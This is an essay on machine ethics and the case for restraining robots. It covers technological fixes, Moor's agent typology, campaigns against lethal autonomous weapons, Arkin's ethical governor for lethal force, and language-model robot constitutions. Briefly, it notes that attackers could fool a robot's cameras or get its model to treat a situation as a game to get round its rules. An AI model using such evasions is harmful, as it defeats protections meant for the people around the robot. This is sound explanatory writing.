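# Fixing Harmful Robots or Holding Them Back: Built-in Ethics, the Illusion of a Technical Solution, and the Case for Restraint

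## What a technological fix is, and how the dispute over robots began

When a robot hurts someone, its maker can repair the machine, confine it or withdraw it. Suppose a robot that carries linen and meals around a care home runs into a resident and breaks her hip. The maker might fit a better sensor and rewrite the software so that the robot gives way to people. It might instead run the robot only at night, or only in corridors that residents do not use, or it might take the robot back. A maker that repairs the robot treats the injury as the result of a defect in the machine, while confining or withdrawing the robot leaves the machine unchanged and alters where, or whether, people have to live with it.

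One group of researchers wants to build robots that behave ethically. Some of their critics would rather slow, limit or stop harmful robots. They argue that work on ethical robots creates an illusion, because it makes the decision about whether to build a machine look like an engineering problem. The dispute arises over both driverless cars and armed robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* defines robots broadly, as physical machines that move and exert force on the world, so the term covers both driverless cars and factory arms that follow a fixed script.

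### Weinberg's definition and its limits

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American nuclear research, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston (2018) in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. A year later, in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that a social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that society finds unacceptable, so solving it requires persuading them all to behave differently. Technological problems, he argued, require far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, for example, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore asked how far engineers could turn social problems into technological ones. He defined a technological fix as a remedy, achievable with modern technology,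 that either removes a social problem without requiring anyone to change their attitudes or alters the problem so that people can resolve it more easily.

One of Weinberg's examples is the safer car. Teaching people to drive carefully is slow and often fails, but a safer car protects its occupants in a severe crash even if the driver is drunk. He took this point from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. He also saw a moral argument for such fixes, which he attributed to water engineers, who ask what right an expert has to tell people not to water their lawns if there is another way to end a shortage. His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had done more for peace than the great religious leaders had, because it gave governments a strong reason to avoid a large war without making anybody more tolerant.

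Weinberg acknowledged that technological fixes have weaknesses. He wrote that they tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold for a time and may then give way, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His own example was the bomb, which imposed a peace that was fragile as long as an aggressor gained so much by attacking and the gap between rich and poor nations stayed open. His cure for this was more technology, in the form of civil defence and cheap nuclear power to desalinate water. He also listed the objections that "social engineers" raise, which are that fixes miss the heart of the problem, are temporary, create new problems, and require social action anyway to put into effect. He conceded that these critics were right: "Technology will never replace social engineering." But he still claimed that a fix gives society more options and more time.

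Under this definition, an ordinary repair is not always a technological fix. If the care-home robot hit the resident because a sensor had failed, replacing the sensor is maintenance. But if the home bought the robot instead of paying for enough staff, and set it to hurry through a crowded corridor at mealtimes, a better sensor is a fix in Weinberg's sense. It may well prevent another broken hip, but the home will still have too few staff.

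### Machine ethics and the artificial moral agent

Machine ethics is the research field that tries to make machines take moral considerations into account when they act. In *Machine Ethics*, a collection of papers, Anderson and Anderson contrast it with the older study of how people ought to use machines, in which the burden of avoiding harm always rests on the user. Someone pushing an ordinary vacuum cleaner decides where it goes, but nobody directs a Roomba, a household robot vacuum, from moment to moment. Anderson and Anderson argue that people who want to hand over work to such machines must give the machines ethical principles, or a procedure for finding those principles, because supervising every movement would cancel the benefit of having the robot.

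Their examples are modest. In one demonstration video, a robot that does little more than give reminders asks a patient to show it her empty pillbox and lectures her about her medication. A relative watches over the internet, with no sign that the patient knows. Later, when she has visitors and sends the robot away, it tells her that she doesn't love it any more. Nobody is injured, but Anderson and Anderson object to the paternalism, the apparent loss of privacy and the false suggestion that the machine can love. They note that a cash machine is much easier to make safe because its designers can foresee everything it might do.

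Where designers cannot foresee everything, some researchers propose an artificial moral agent, a robot or program that makes moral judgements without a person deciding in real time. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, writes that engineers can build one from the top down, by coding a moral theory or a list of rules, or from the bottom up, by rewarding the system for good conduct until it learns. He expects that they will have to combine the two and add something like emotional and social skill. Either engineers build moral faculties into autonomous machines, he writes, or society must stop them from developing such machines for an ever wider range of work.

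How demanding this project is depends on what "ethical" means when someone says it of a machine, and the philosopher James Moor drew the distinctions that the field still uses. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, starts from the observation that any machine which can help or harm people has an ethical impact, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. He then separates three more demanding cases:

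- An implicit ethical agent is safe by design. Moor's examples are the devices that warn a pilot of nearby ground and the cash machine that limits daily withdrawals. The designers did the moral thinking.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in varied situations, decide what it should do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent makes such judgements too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something), as normal adult humans do.

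A bumper that cuts the motor on contact would make the care-home robot an implicit agent. As an explicit agent, it would have to work out, for example, whether to interrupt a medicine round to stay with a resident who has fallen. Moor thought full agency was too high a target for the time being and implicit agency too low, so he proposed that the field aim for explicit agents, though he admitted in 2009 that sophisticated ones existed only in fiction. Anderson and Anderson report the objection that a neural network that learns ethical behaviour from examples falls somewhere between implicit and explicit agents. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether the typology still has regulatory value now that the European Union has its AI Act.

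Moor also said that a robot without full agency would have no rights, so people could repair or reprogram one that behaved badly. He added that even if a robot could decide well what a woman should eat for her next meal, she might justifiably prefer to decide for herself. On his view, even a successful machine-ethics programme would leave open whether people should let the machine decide.

### Forms of restraint

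Restraint here means any decision to slow, limit, suspend or forgo a system. The mildest form limits where the system is used, so the care-home robot keeps working, but away from residents. Machine ethicists themselves recommend such limits. Susan Leigh Anderson, for example, advises against letting machines act autonomously in domains where people disagree about what correct behaviour is.

A suspension takes a particular machine or model out of service while someone finds out what went wrong, and everyone expects it to return if the answer is reassuring. A moratorium halts a whole class of systems for a set time or until stated conditions hold. The best-known proposal for one in this field came from Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) urged states to adopt national moratoria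 on lethal autonomous robots, defined as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. According to a summary by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), he wanted to halt their testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use. The halt would last until states had established a framework for the future of these weapons, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

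A ban has no set end date. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School, asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international instrument. A company or government can also choose not to build, either by dropping a project or by never starting it. It needs no treaty to do so, but its decision binds nobody else.

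Real measures do not always fit a single category. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which held back the development and fielding of lethal autonomous robots unless officials followed certain procedures. Heyns welcomed this as "a form of moratorium". One could just as fairly call it a licensing system, because the weapons may go ahead once the procedures are complete. Two useful questions about any proposed restraint are what would end it and who decides when that has happened.

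### Kinds of robot harm

The broken hip was an accident, but other robots do harm because a person wants them to. Human Rights Watch fears that repressive rulers could turn robots on their own people without worrying that soldiers might refuse to fire. In that case of misuse, the robots would be working perfectly. Discrimination is harder to see. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) explains bias as unfair judgement influenced by a characteristic that is irrelevant to the matter at hand. A security robot that stopped people because of their skin colour would be a clear example. An autonomous weapon can be designed to harm people.

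A fix that works for one of these harms may be useless against another. Better sensors can prevent collisions, but they can't stop an owner who means to hurt someone. A software lock might stop a thief, though not a government that holds the key. Engineers can correct a biased decision rule once somebody has decided which characteristics are irrelevant, but that decision is not an engineering question. Defenders of more accurate weapons hope they will spare civilians, but people who believe no machine should decide to kill would object just as much to a weapon that never made a mistake.

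Restraint is just as uneven. A ban on autonomous weapons would change nothing in the care home. A city that keeps driverless cars off its roads avoids the crashes they would cause, but still has the crashes they would have prevented.

### From a symposium to a campaign, 2005–2013

Machine ethics took shape as a field in the autumn of 2005, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, held a symposium on it. The organisers said it was time to add an ethical dimension to at least some machines. They hoped the research would ease concern about autonomous systems, and suggested that all fear of machine intelligence might stem from the prospect of autonomous machines without ethics. The papers listed by AAAI (2005) include a study of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and one on the Utilibot, a project for a mobile robot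 based on utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

Both approaches came to public attention in 2009. Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong. The roboticist Ronald Arkin published a book on governing lethal robots, in which he proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks a use of force when coded rules forbid it. That September, after a two-day meeting in Sheffield, a roboticist, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for urgent discussion of an arms control regime, including a prohibition on armed autonomous systems, on the grounds that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

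The two camps overlapped. At an experts' workshop in Berlin in October 2010, a majority of participants endorsed a statement calling for a ban on autonomous armed robots and for limits on the range, payload, numbers and endurance of remotely operated ones. Allen and Wallach both signed it, since wanting robots to have moral faculties did not commit them to wanting those robots armed.

Until then this had been an argument among specialists. On 19 October 2012 seven non-governmental organisations, including ICRAC and Human Rights Watch, met in New York and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Losing Humanity* came out a month later, two days before the American directive. It rejected the roboticists' proposals for software that would keep weapons within the law, on the ground that applying the law of war often requires human judgement. The Campaign launched publicly in London in April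 2013 with a call for a pre-emptive ban. In a statement for the launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) said the matter was urgent because investment, technological momentum and new military doctrine could soon make the weapons impossible to stop.

Heyns's report, from the same spring, set out the disagreement much as it stands today. Some critics, he wrote, argue that robots could never meet the requirements of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and that even if they could, nobody should give them the power to decide who lives and dies. Others see a legitimate military advance that might, within proper bounds, save lives on all sides, so that rejecting it altogether could mean failing to protect life. Twenty states spoke when he presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*,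 none of them questioned his view that the weapons needed urgent attention. Only the United Kingdom publicly opposed a ban, saying that existing international law was enough. In November, the members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons agreed to begin formal talks.

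## The case for building robots that follow ethical rules

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen write about autonomous machines of every kind, and Susan and Michael Anderson mostly about machines that look after people. Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, studies robots that work alongside people, while Ronald Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has spent years on armed ones. All six think that robots need some moral competence of their own. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, give the reasoning in roughly this form:

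1. Autonomous machines are coming, whether people like it or not.
2. Designers cannot foresee every situation that such a machine will meet.
3. A machine that does harm in ignorance may be blameless, as a toaster that catches fire is blameless, but that is no protection for the person it harms.
4. To keep harm low, the machine must therefore recognise the possible consequences of its actions and choose between them accordingly.

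Allen and colleagues want engineers to build a machine that acts as if it were moral. They set aside the question of whether a machine can really be moral.

### The claim that the machines are coming anyway

In 2006 the evidence for this claim was mostly a list of machines already in use, such as robot couriers in hospitals and driverless trains at airports. London Underground first tested driverless trains in April 1964, but rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers doubted the safety claims. Four decades later, a computer was driving the Central Line's trains, but a person still sat in the cab. Allen and colleagues suspect some hubris in the passengers' faith in human drivers. But trains are an odd example for them to use, because workers and passengers kept a driver on board for forty years without a treaty or a ban.

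Allen narrowed the claim five years later. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), an essay for the *New York Times*, he allowed that "prohibitionists" might succeed in some areas, such as robot arms control. But he did not believe they could "contain the spread of increasingly autonomous robots into homes, eldercare, and public spaces", because people wanted machines that did chores and errands without constant monitoring, and banks and retailers already depended on software that ran without a human in the loop. He was sensitive to the worry that talk of moral machines might lower the barriers to war, but thought pessimists about technology had overstated their case for centuries.

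This forecast weakens the argument for ethical weapons. If states can keep armed robots out of service, anyone who wants to build ethical ones can't argue that armed robots are coming anyway, and needs another reason. By contrast, Allen holds that robots will arrive in the home regardless, and that people can only influence how well they behave.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

Hundreds of engineers in different companies and laboratories may contribute to one machine, and Allen and colleagues point out that perhaps none of them fully understands how the assembled system will respond to new inputs. In a minor example they give, Allen drove from Texas to California and did not try to use a particular credit card until he was near the Pacific. Because there was no trail of purchases across the country, the card company's computer classed the transaction as suspicious and flagged his account.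 He telephoned, and an employee removed the flag after hearing his explanation. Allen and colleagues then ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. The worry is fair, although an employee, rather than a more sophisticated program, solved Allen's problem.

The Andersons' *Robot Be Good*, a call for ethical machines in Scientific American, opens in an assisted-living facility and argues that robots face ethical quandaries even in ordinary situations. ISPR's *Personal robots are coming into your home* (2018), which cites the Andersons, gives harder examples: a child tells a robot to pour a hot drink on a younger sibling, or a companion robot must decide whether to report a child's confidences to the parents. A designer who anticipates the first case can forbid the action with one line of code. The second is more difficult because either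 telling the parents or keeping quiet may be wrong, and which is worse depends on what the child said.

Allen's answer to such cases is what he calls functional morality. A machine has it if it is sensitive to the ethically relevant features of a situation and can adjust its actions to human norms, whether or not it has anything like free will. He contrasts this with operational morality, where the engineer has settled the moral question in advance. A car with a breathalyser wired to its ignition has operational morality, and in Moor's terms it is an implicit ethical agent. It will not start for a driver who has had too much to drink, even one who had a couple of drinks with dinner and now has a four-year-old in the back seat who urgently needs a doctor. A car with functional morality could use traffic reports and actuarial tables to estimate the chance of a crash. It could also let the driver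 override the lock and record the override in a black box, as evidence after an accident of who had taken responsibility. Allen concedes that the estimate only defers the question of how to weigh the risk of a crash against the risk to the child.

None of this shows that the machine should do the judging, since a robot that meets something new could stop and call a person. Allen and colleagues raise this possibility, and wonder whether a robot that hands over control whenever all its options might cause harm is autonomous enough. Their conclusion also depends on the engineering succeeding. If there turn out to be clear limits to what engineers can develop or manage, they say, people will have to turn away from "a false reliance on autonomous systems" and towards more human intervention.

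The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thought that building robots to follow ethical rules was the wrong approach, or at least badly described. In an online forum on Allen's essay, he argued that a slight difference between two situations can change what it is right to do, and that no set of rules captures how. People rely on judgement instead. He wrote that engineers should not be trying to make machines follow moral principles, since nobody has any idea how to make them do it in the right way. He thought a network that learned from earlier cases, much as children do under guidance, might have better prospects, and that engineers might then copy all of its practical skill into other machines.

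Allen replied that he too regarded principles as rules of thumb, which pick out features that mattered in one case and may matter in the next. But even if full moral agency was the wrong target, he wanted "a much more detailed case about the potential risks" before he would agree that nobody should attempt something more limited. This effectively puts the burden of proof on those who favor restraint, which is reasonable given his forecast that household robots will spread anyway, but harder to justify for a machine that people could still decide against.

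Machine ethicists also expect their work to change which robots people will accept. According to Allen and colleagues, the ability to make moral decisions will let companies deploy machines in settings that would otherwise seem too risky. They count this as a benefit, but critics fear it. ISPR's article suggests that the work might also improve people by starting a global conversation about values.

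It is less clear how to tell whether an artificial moral agent has succeeded. Allen and two other colleagues had earlier suggested a "Moral Turing Test", in which an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with every identifying reference removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance. Allen and his colleagues noted that matching human beings might be too low a standard.

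### Arkin's claim that robots could spare civilians

Arkin also compares robots with people, arguing that lethal autonomous systems could in time behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers and so harm fewer civilians. This gives him a reason to build ethical weapons even if Allen is right that states could prohibit them. Arkin has also supported a moratorium, so his argument does not commit him to fielding such weapons now.

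Arkin's best-developed reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast has to decide whether to fire before knowing who is inside, because waiting may cost the soldier's life. Soldiers who kill civilians in such circumstances can plead self-defence. A robot can wait until it is surer of what it is looking at, because if it waits too long, the army loses only a machine. Arkin argues that a robot can and should value civilian lives above its own continued existence, which he thinks few soldiers, if any, could do. He admits that nobody can guarantee that a lethal robot would have this capability, but he holds that it must have it to be ethical.

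He also expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and he notes that designers can leave out anger, which drives some soldiers to commit crimes. Robots already lack anger, but the claim about sensors is a forecast, and whether a robot puts civilians' safety before its own depends on the army that orders it. An army may not want an expensive robot to sit still under fire.

### How the ethical governor works

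Arkin tried to turn the thesis into software. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he proposed a three-part project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and won three years of support, though it was not clear when, or if, the Department of Defense would use the result. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe the prototype in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept the steam engine within safe bounds.

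The governor is software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the motors and weapons that would carry it out. When a proposal involves lethal force, the governor either allows it or replaces it with a null response, which in the prototype means the robot resumes its mission without firing. Arkin and colleagues describe this as forcing a second opinion.

The governor first needs facts that a logic program can use. For each object of interest, the robot's perception system supplies a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a number for how certain the classification is. People set a certainty threshold for each class before the mission. The robot may not attack a target whose certainty is below the threshold, although it could manoeuvre to get a better look. The governor combines these readings with mission data to produce logical assertions, for example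 that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, or that the target is inside a designated kill zone or close to a medical facility. It posts the assertions to a shared store, the "evidence blackboard", and recalculates them each time the robot proposes an action.

The rules are formulas that these assertions make true or false. A forbidding constraint describes a situation in which the robot must not fire. For instance, the constraint that protects cultural property is true if the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. An obligating constraint describes a situation in which the robot's orders require it to fire. The robot stores the laws of war in long-term memory, because they rarely change, and the rules of engagement for each mission in short-term memory.

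Call the active forbidding constraints F₁ to Fₘ and the active obligating constraints O₁ to Oₙ. A proposed attack goes forward only if

¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

The governor permits an attack only if every forbidding constraint is false and at least one obligating constraint is true. It checks the forbidding constraints first, and if any of them is true, it stops the attack. When the governor suppresses an attack, it reports which constraint was responsible so that the robot or its commander can plan something else. If a target the robot had already identified has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm treats that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

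An attack that passes this test then goes to a proportionality check. Arkin and colleagues base it on a principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that soldiers must take active steps to reduce harm to civilians, as well as not aiming at them. The program works like this:

1. It selects the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. It goes through the positions from which the robot could release that weapon and destroy the target, and discards any that would break a forbidding constraint.
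3. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", meaning the damage to buildings and the casualties among noncombatants, enemy fighters and friendly troops, and it keeps the position with the lowest total.
4. It compares the result with a table of how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. If the damage is too great, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again.
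5. If it runs out of weapons, it suppresses the attack.

The table permits no collateral damage at the lowest level of necessity and a high degree of it at the highest. Arkin and colleagues describe the values as purely hypothetical. A working system would need real ones, and somebody would have to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given target before software could apply that decision.

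People keep control at several points. The algorithm does not run unless somebody has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it. Each constraint has a flag that marks it as active or inactive, and operator overrides use the same flag. An inactive constraint has no effect on the mission. Changes to the long-term memory, which stores the laws of war, need "two-key" permission. These controls let a commander correct a rule that does not fit the situation, but the governor then restrains a commander only as far as the people who hold these permissions allow.

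### A convoy near a hospital

In one of their simulator demonstrations, Arkin and colleagues follow an attack through every stage. An unmanned aircraft armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs is hunting enemy forces along a set flight path when it finds a convoy inside a kill zone. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north, and a stationary taxi is to the south. In this demonstration, the aircraft proposes to attack any enemy it identifies, so it proposes to attack the convoy.

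The governor records its assertions and tests the prohibitions. None applies, because the convoy is inside the permitted zone and can be attacked without hitting the hospital. The governor then tests the obligations and finds that one applies, a rule that requires engaging enemy convoys, so the attack goes to the proportionality check.

The program selects a bomb, which in the prototype's invented figures has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20 per cent for a missile. It then searches for a position from which to release the bomb. Some positions would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Others would damage the apartment building, and the target is not important enough to justify that. The program finds a position that spares both buildings and keeps expected civilian casualties low, though not at zero, because the blast may kill whoever is in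 the taxi. The table allows limited collateral damage at this level of necessity, so the governor permits the attack.

In a companion demonstration, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so one prohibition applies and the aircraft flies on.

As the taxi example shows, "ethical" here means that the governor holds the robot to a coded version of the law of war, which permits some civilian deaths. Human soldiers follow the same standard, so it would be unfair to blame the software for it. A bigger difficulty is that the simulated aircraft is already given the information about which vehicles are the enemy's and which one is a taxi. Arkin and colleagues call it "a major assumption" that a robot can tell targets apart accurately in the fog of war, although they believe that this will ultimately be possible. Their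 prototype shows how a robot could use correct facts to reach a lawful decision, but not how it would get those facts.

It is also hard to reconcile with the premise that designers cannot foresee everything. In 2006 Allen and colleagues described a "bounded morality", in which a machine behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. The governor's morality is bounded in this way. It protects the mourners because someone wrote a rule about cultural property and counted cemeteries under it. Arkin's group later proposed an additional component, the ethical adaptor, which uses a model of moral emotions so that a robot can change its behaviour in response to the effects of its actions. However, the adaptor can learn from harm only after the robot has caused it.

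### Constitutions for robots that run on language models

Arkin and colleagues had to express each rule as a formula. In 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's fictional laws into robots because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* to show how much has changed. Engineers can now give rules in plain English to a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory where Sermanet and colleagues work, uses these models to plan what robots do, along with vision-language models, which also take in images. Its researchers call a written list of rules for a robot a constitution.

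Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), also at Google DeepMind, wrote a robot constitution by hand for *AutoRT*. To gather training data, they had 53 robots try out tasks in real offices, kitchens and cafeterias across four buildings over seven months. One person supervised three to five mobile robots at a time, so nobody could check every task before a robot attempted it. The constitution has foundational rules, which adapt Asimov's laws, and safety rules, which discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. It also has "embodiment" rules about what the robot can physically manage. For example, the robot has only one arm, so it should not try to open a fridge and take out a drink. Much of this is closer to a list of the robot's limitations than to ethics.

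The system prompts a language model with the rules twice. First, a vision-language model describes the scene in front of the camera and names some of the objects. A language model then receives this description along with the constitution and proposes tasks for the robot. The proposals do not always follow the rules, so a language model reviews them, prompted again with the constitution and with a summary of the robot's skills. For each task, it either chooses a method, which may be to have a person operate the robot remotely, or gives a reason to reject the task. Ahn and colleagues warn that even the right prompt does not guarantee that such models will be safe, so they also added conventional robot safety controls.

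A list of rules that a few engineers write by hand will miss unusual situations, the problem Allen and colleagues began with. Sermanet and colleagues try to solve it by generating rules from pictures of everyday places. They start with a frame from a video of a home or office where nothing is wrong. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator makes the change. The vision-language model then generates several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, because picking up the chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing a dining table. Finally, it writes rules that would prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

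This produces far more rules than anyone would want to read. To assemble a constitution, the researchers have a program go through the list and add only rules that the constitution does not already cover and that create no ethical conflict. They can also have a language model amend a rule. The model invents a case in which following the rule would be a mistake, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases. When they applied this method to Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, the model invented a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery and amended the law to let the robot minimise harm instead. After about ten rounds, the rules tend to become general and wordy.

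Engineers place the finished text at the start of the model's prompt. The model then receives an image, a description of the context and a proposed instruction, and must state whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef is instructed to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model answers that this breaks the rule on fire hazards, cites the rule by number, and suggests turning off the stove first. The governor similarly reported the constraint behind a suppressed attack. Unlike with the governor, nobody had to define a stove or a hazard in advance, because the model interprets the words itself. This makes the rules far more flexible, but how well they work depends on how well the model interprets them.

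Sermanet and colleagues argue that a constitution is useful even if some models can already recognize that an unattended stove is dangerous. Knowledge varies between models, and the smaller ones that can run fast enough for a robot may lack what is relevant. People can also read a written rule, argue about it and change it. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever somebody is near, while a hospital may need them to work close to patients. The care home with the linen robot could write its own rule about corridors at mealtimes. Sermanet and colleagues do not propose one constitution for every robot, and they insist that people review each one before use.

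They also say that a constitution written into a prompt is not a secure system. An attacker who can deceive the robot's cameras, or get the model to treat the situation as a game, may get around even the best rules. They therefore sketch a "safety brain", a separate, guarded module that would check each instruction from the robot's main model against the constitution before the body could act on it. This is close to Arkin's second opinion, with a language model in place of the logic program. They built only a secondary check against the constitution, and they say that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

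Google DeepMind's more recent robots divide the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a set of models, released in July 2026, that includes one for reasoning and one for movement. The reasoning model plans the task and calls on the movement model as a tool. Safety rules can also be applied at this step, since the reasoning model can refuse an unsafe call or ask a person for help when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the reasoning model halts a humanoid robot when somebody is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. Both announcements mention safety constraints but not a constitution. For the version of the movement model that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind (2026) advises developers to add a reasoning model for this kind of safety, as one layer among several.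 *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company's general account of its approach, compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone.

Developers can also train the model itself so that it tends to respond safely, in which case there may be no written rule for a care home to read or amend. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists both constitutions and safety training among the measures for Google's Gemini Robotics models. It also describes systems that keep the check outside the model, much as Arkin did. One of them, Safety Chip, tests each proposed action against rules about what may happen and in what order, blocks any violation and prompts the model to try again. Another, RoboSafe, generates its own safety checks, runs them on the proposed action and the robot's recent history, and either blocks the action or requests a new plan.

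## The argument that ethical machines give an illusion of a solution

The fear behind this argument goes back at least to 1954. In a book from that year, as Schwarz recounts in *On the new demise of ethics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might come to think it better to leave difficult moral decisions to machines. Critics of machine ethics gradually developed this fear into an argument, and no single critic seems to have made the whole argument first. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) cites two works from 2008. In one, Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller wanted designers to keep responsibility "tethered to humans". In the other, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots should remain in the service of owners who are responsible for them.

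A review of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questioned their evidence that the world needs moral machines. They had pointed to the American blackout of 2003, when control systems shut down power plants and left people almost no time to step in. The reviewer replied that a power network is very different from a service robot, and that it is easier to judge who is responsible for a robot in one place. Allen and Wallach later wrote a chapter titled "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?", which names two of the objections they faced.

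People who speak of an illusion may have different complaints in mind. Suppose the care home with too few staff adds an ethics program to its linen robot. One critic says the program cannot work, because no machine can judge what a resident needs. Another says it works but does only what a bumper would do, so the maker has solved a safety problem and called it morality. A third accepts that the program is excellent, but complains that the managers now discuss the robot's behavior instead of whether to hire more nurses. Better engineering would address the first complaint, and a more honest label would address the second. Neither would get the managers to consider hiring nurses again, and a very good program might make them less likely to do so.

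### Whether a machine can be ethical at all

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks machines cannot be moral. BioEdge's *Can machines be moral?* (2025) describes his example of a son who must choose between keeping his ailing father alive and letting him die so that his organs can save three other people. An app might give the son expert advice, but he would still be responsible for the choice, and it matters that the man is his father. A machine could copy what a good son does, but it could not act as a son. Sparrow also thinks that, for the foreseeable future, machines will lack the kind of personality they would need for the idea of their feeling remorse to make sense.

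This is a good argument against calling a robot a full ethical agent in Moor's sense, but most machine ethicists want something less. Fabio Fossa, writing in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), regards these machines as tools that work within constraints people care about. Their morality, he writes, "lies entirely in our eyes and hands". A robot that waits until a frightened patient has calmed down may spare her some distress without being capable of remorse. If Sparrow is right, its owner still cannot pass the blame to it. Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* (2016) is more cautious than Sparrow about the distant future, saying "We don't know" whether humanlike robots will ever deserve equal moral standing with people.

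A more practical doubt is whether anyone can write morality as a program. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer that people also struggle to write down how to be an expert at the board game Go, yet programs have become expert at it. But a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and a program can learn from the result. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that moral decisions aren't scored this way. If a driverless car goes over a cliff and kills its passenger to save five people in another car, people will still disagree about whether that was right.

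Formosa and Ryan reply that people broadly agree on some matters, including the laws of war and the main principles of medical ethics, and often have to act even when they disagree. In their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Susan and Michael Anderson keep to their stricter view that machines should not act on their own where people disagree about what is right. On their view, moral disagreement limits where ethical machines may work but does not rule out machine ethics.

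### Safety under another name

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask why anybody should want to build artificial moral agents, leaving aside whether engineers can. They reject seven reasons that machine ethicists have given, although they count six. Poulsen and his co-authors answer separately, and some of them side with the critics.

The claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable is weak. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots are entering hospitals and armies, but deny that these robots must therefore reason about ethics. They point out that trainers make therapy dogs safe and reliable around frail people without expecting the dogs to be moral. Their other example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator decides what to do. If the chance of harm were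 enough to require moral reasoning, as they take Matthias Scheutz to imply, then industrial robots would need it too, and so would kettles and fridges if leaks of personal data count as harm.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built ethical robots, agrees that they are not inevitable. He writes that in 2019 it was premature to call for a halt to their commercial development, because the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. Fossa objects to the Corti example because Corti only advises. If an emergency service automated the operator's whole job, it would also hand over the moral part. Formosa and Ryan make the same point about a driverless car that has to brake in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone.

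The remaining claim is conditional. If people hand over an entire task that requires moral judgement, someone has to deal with that judgement. Fossa grants that people can always decide not to hand over such a task, but he thinks it naive to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds.

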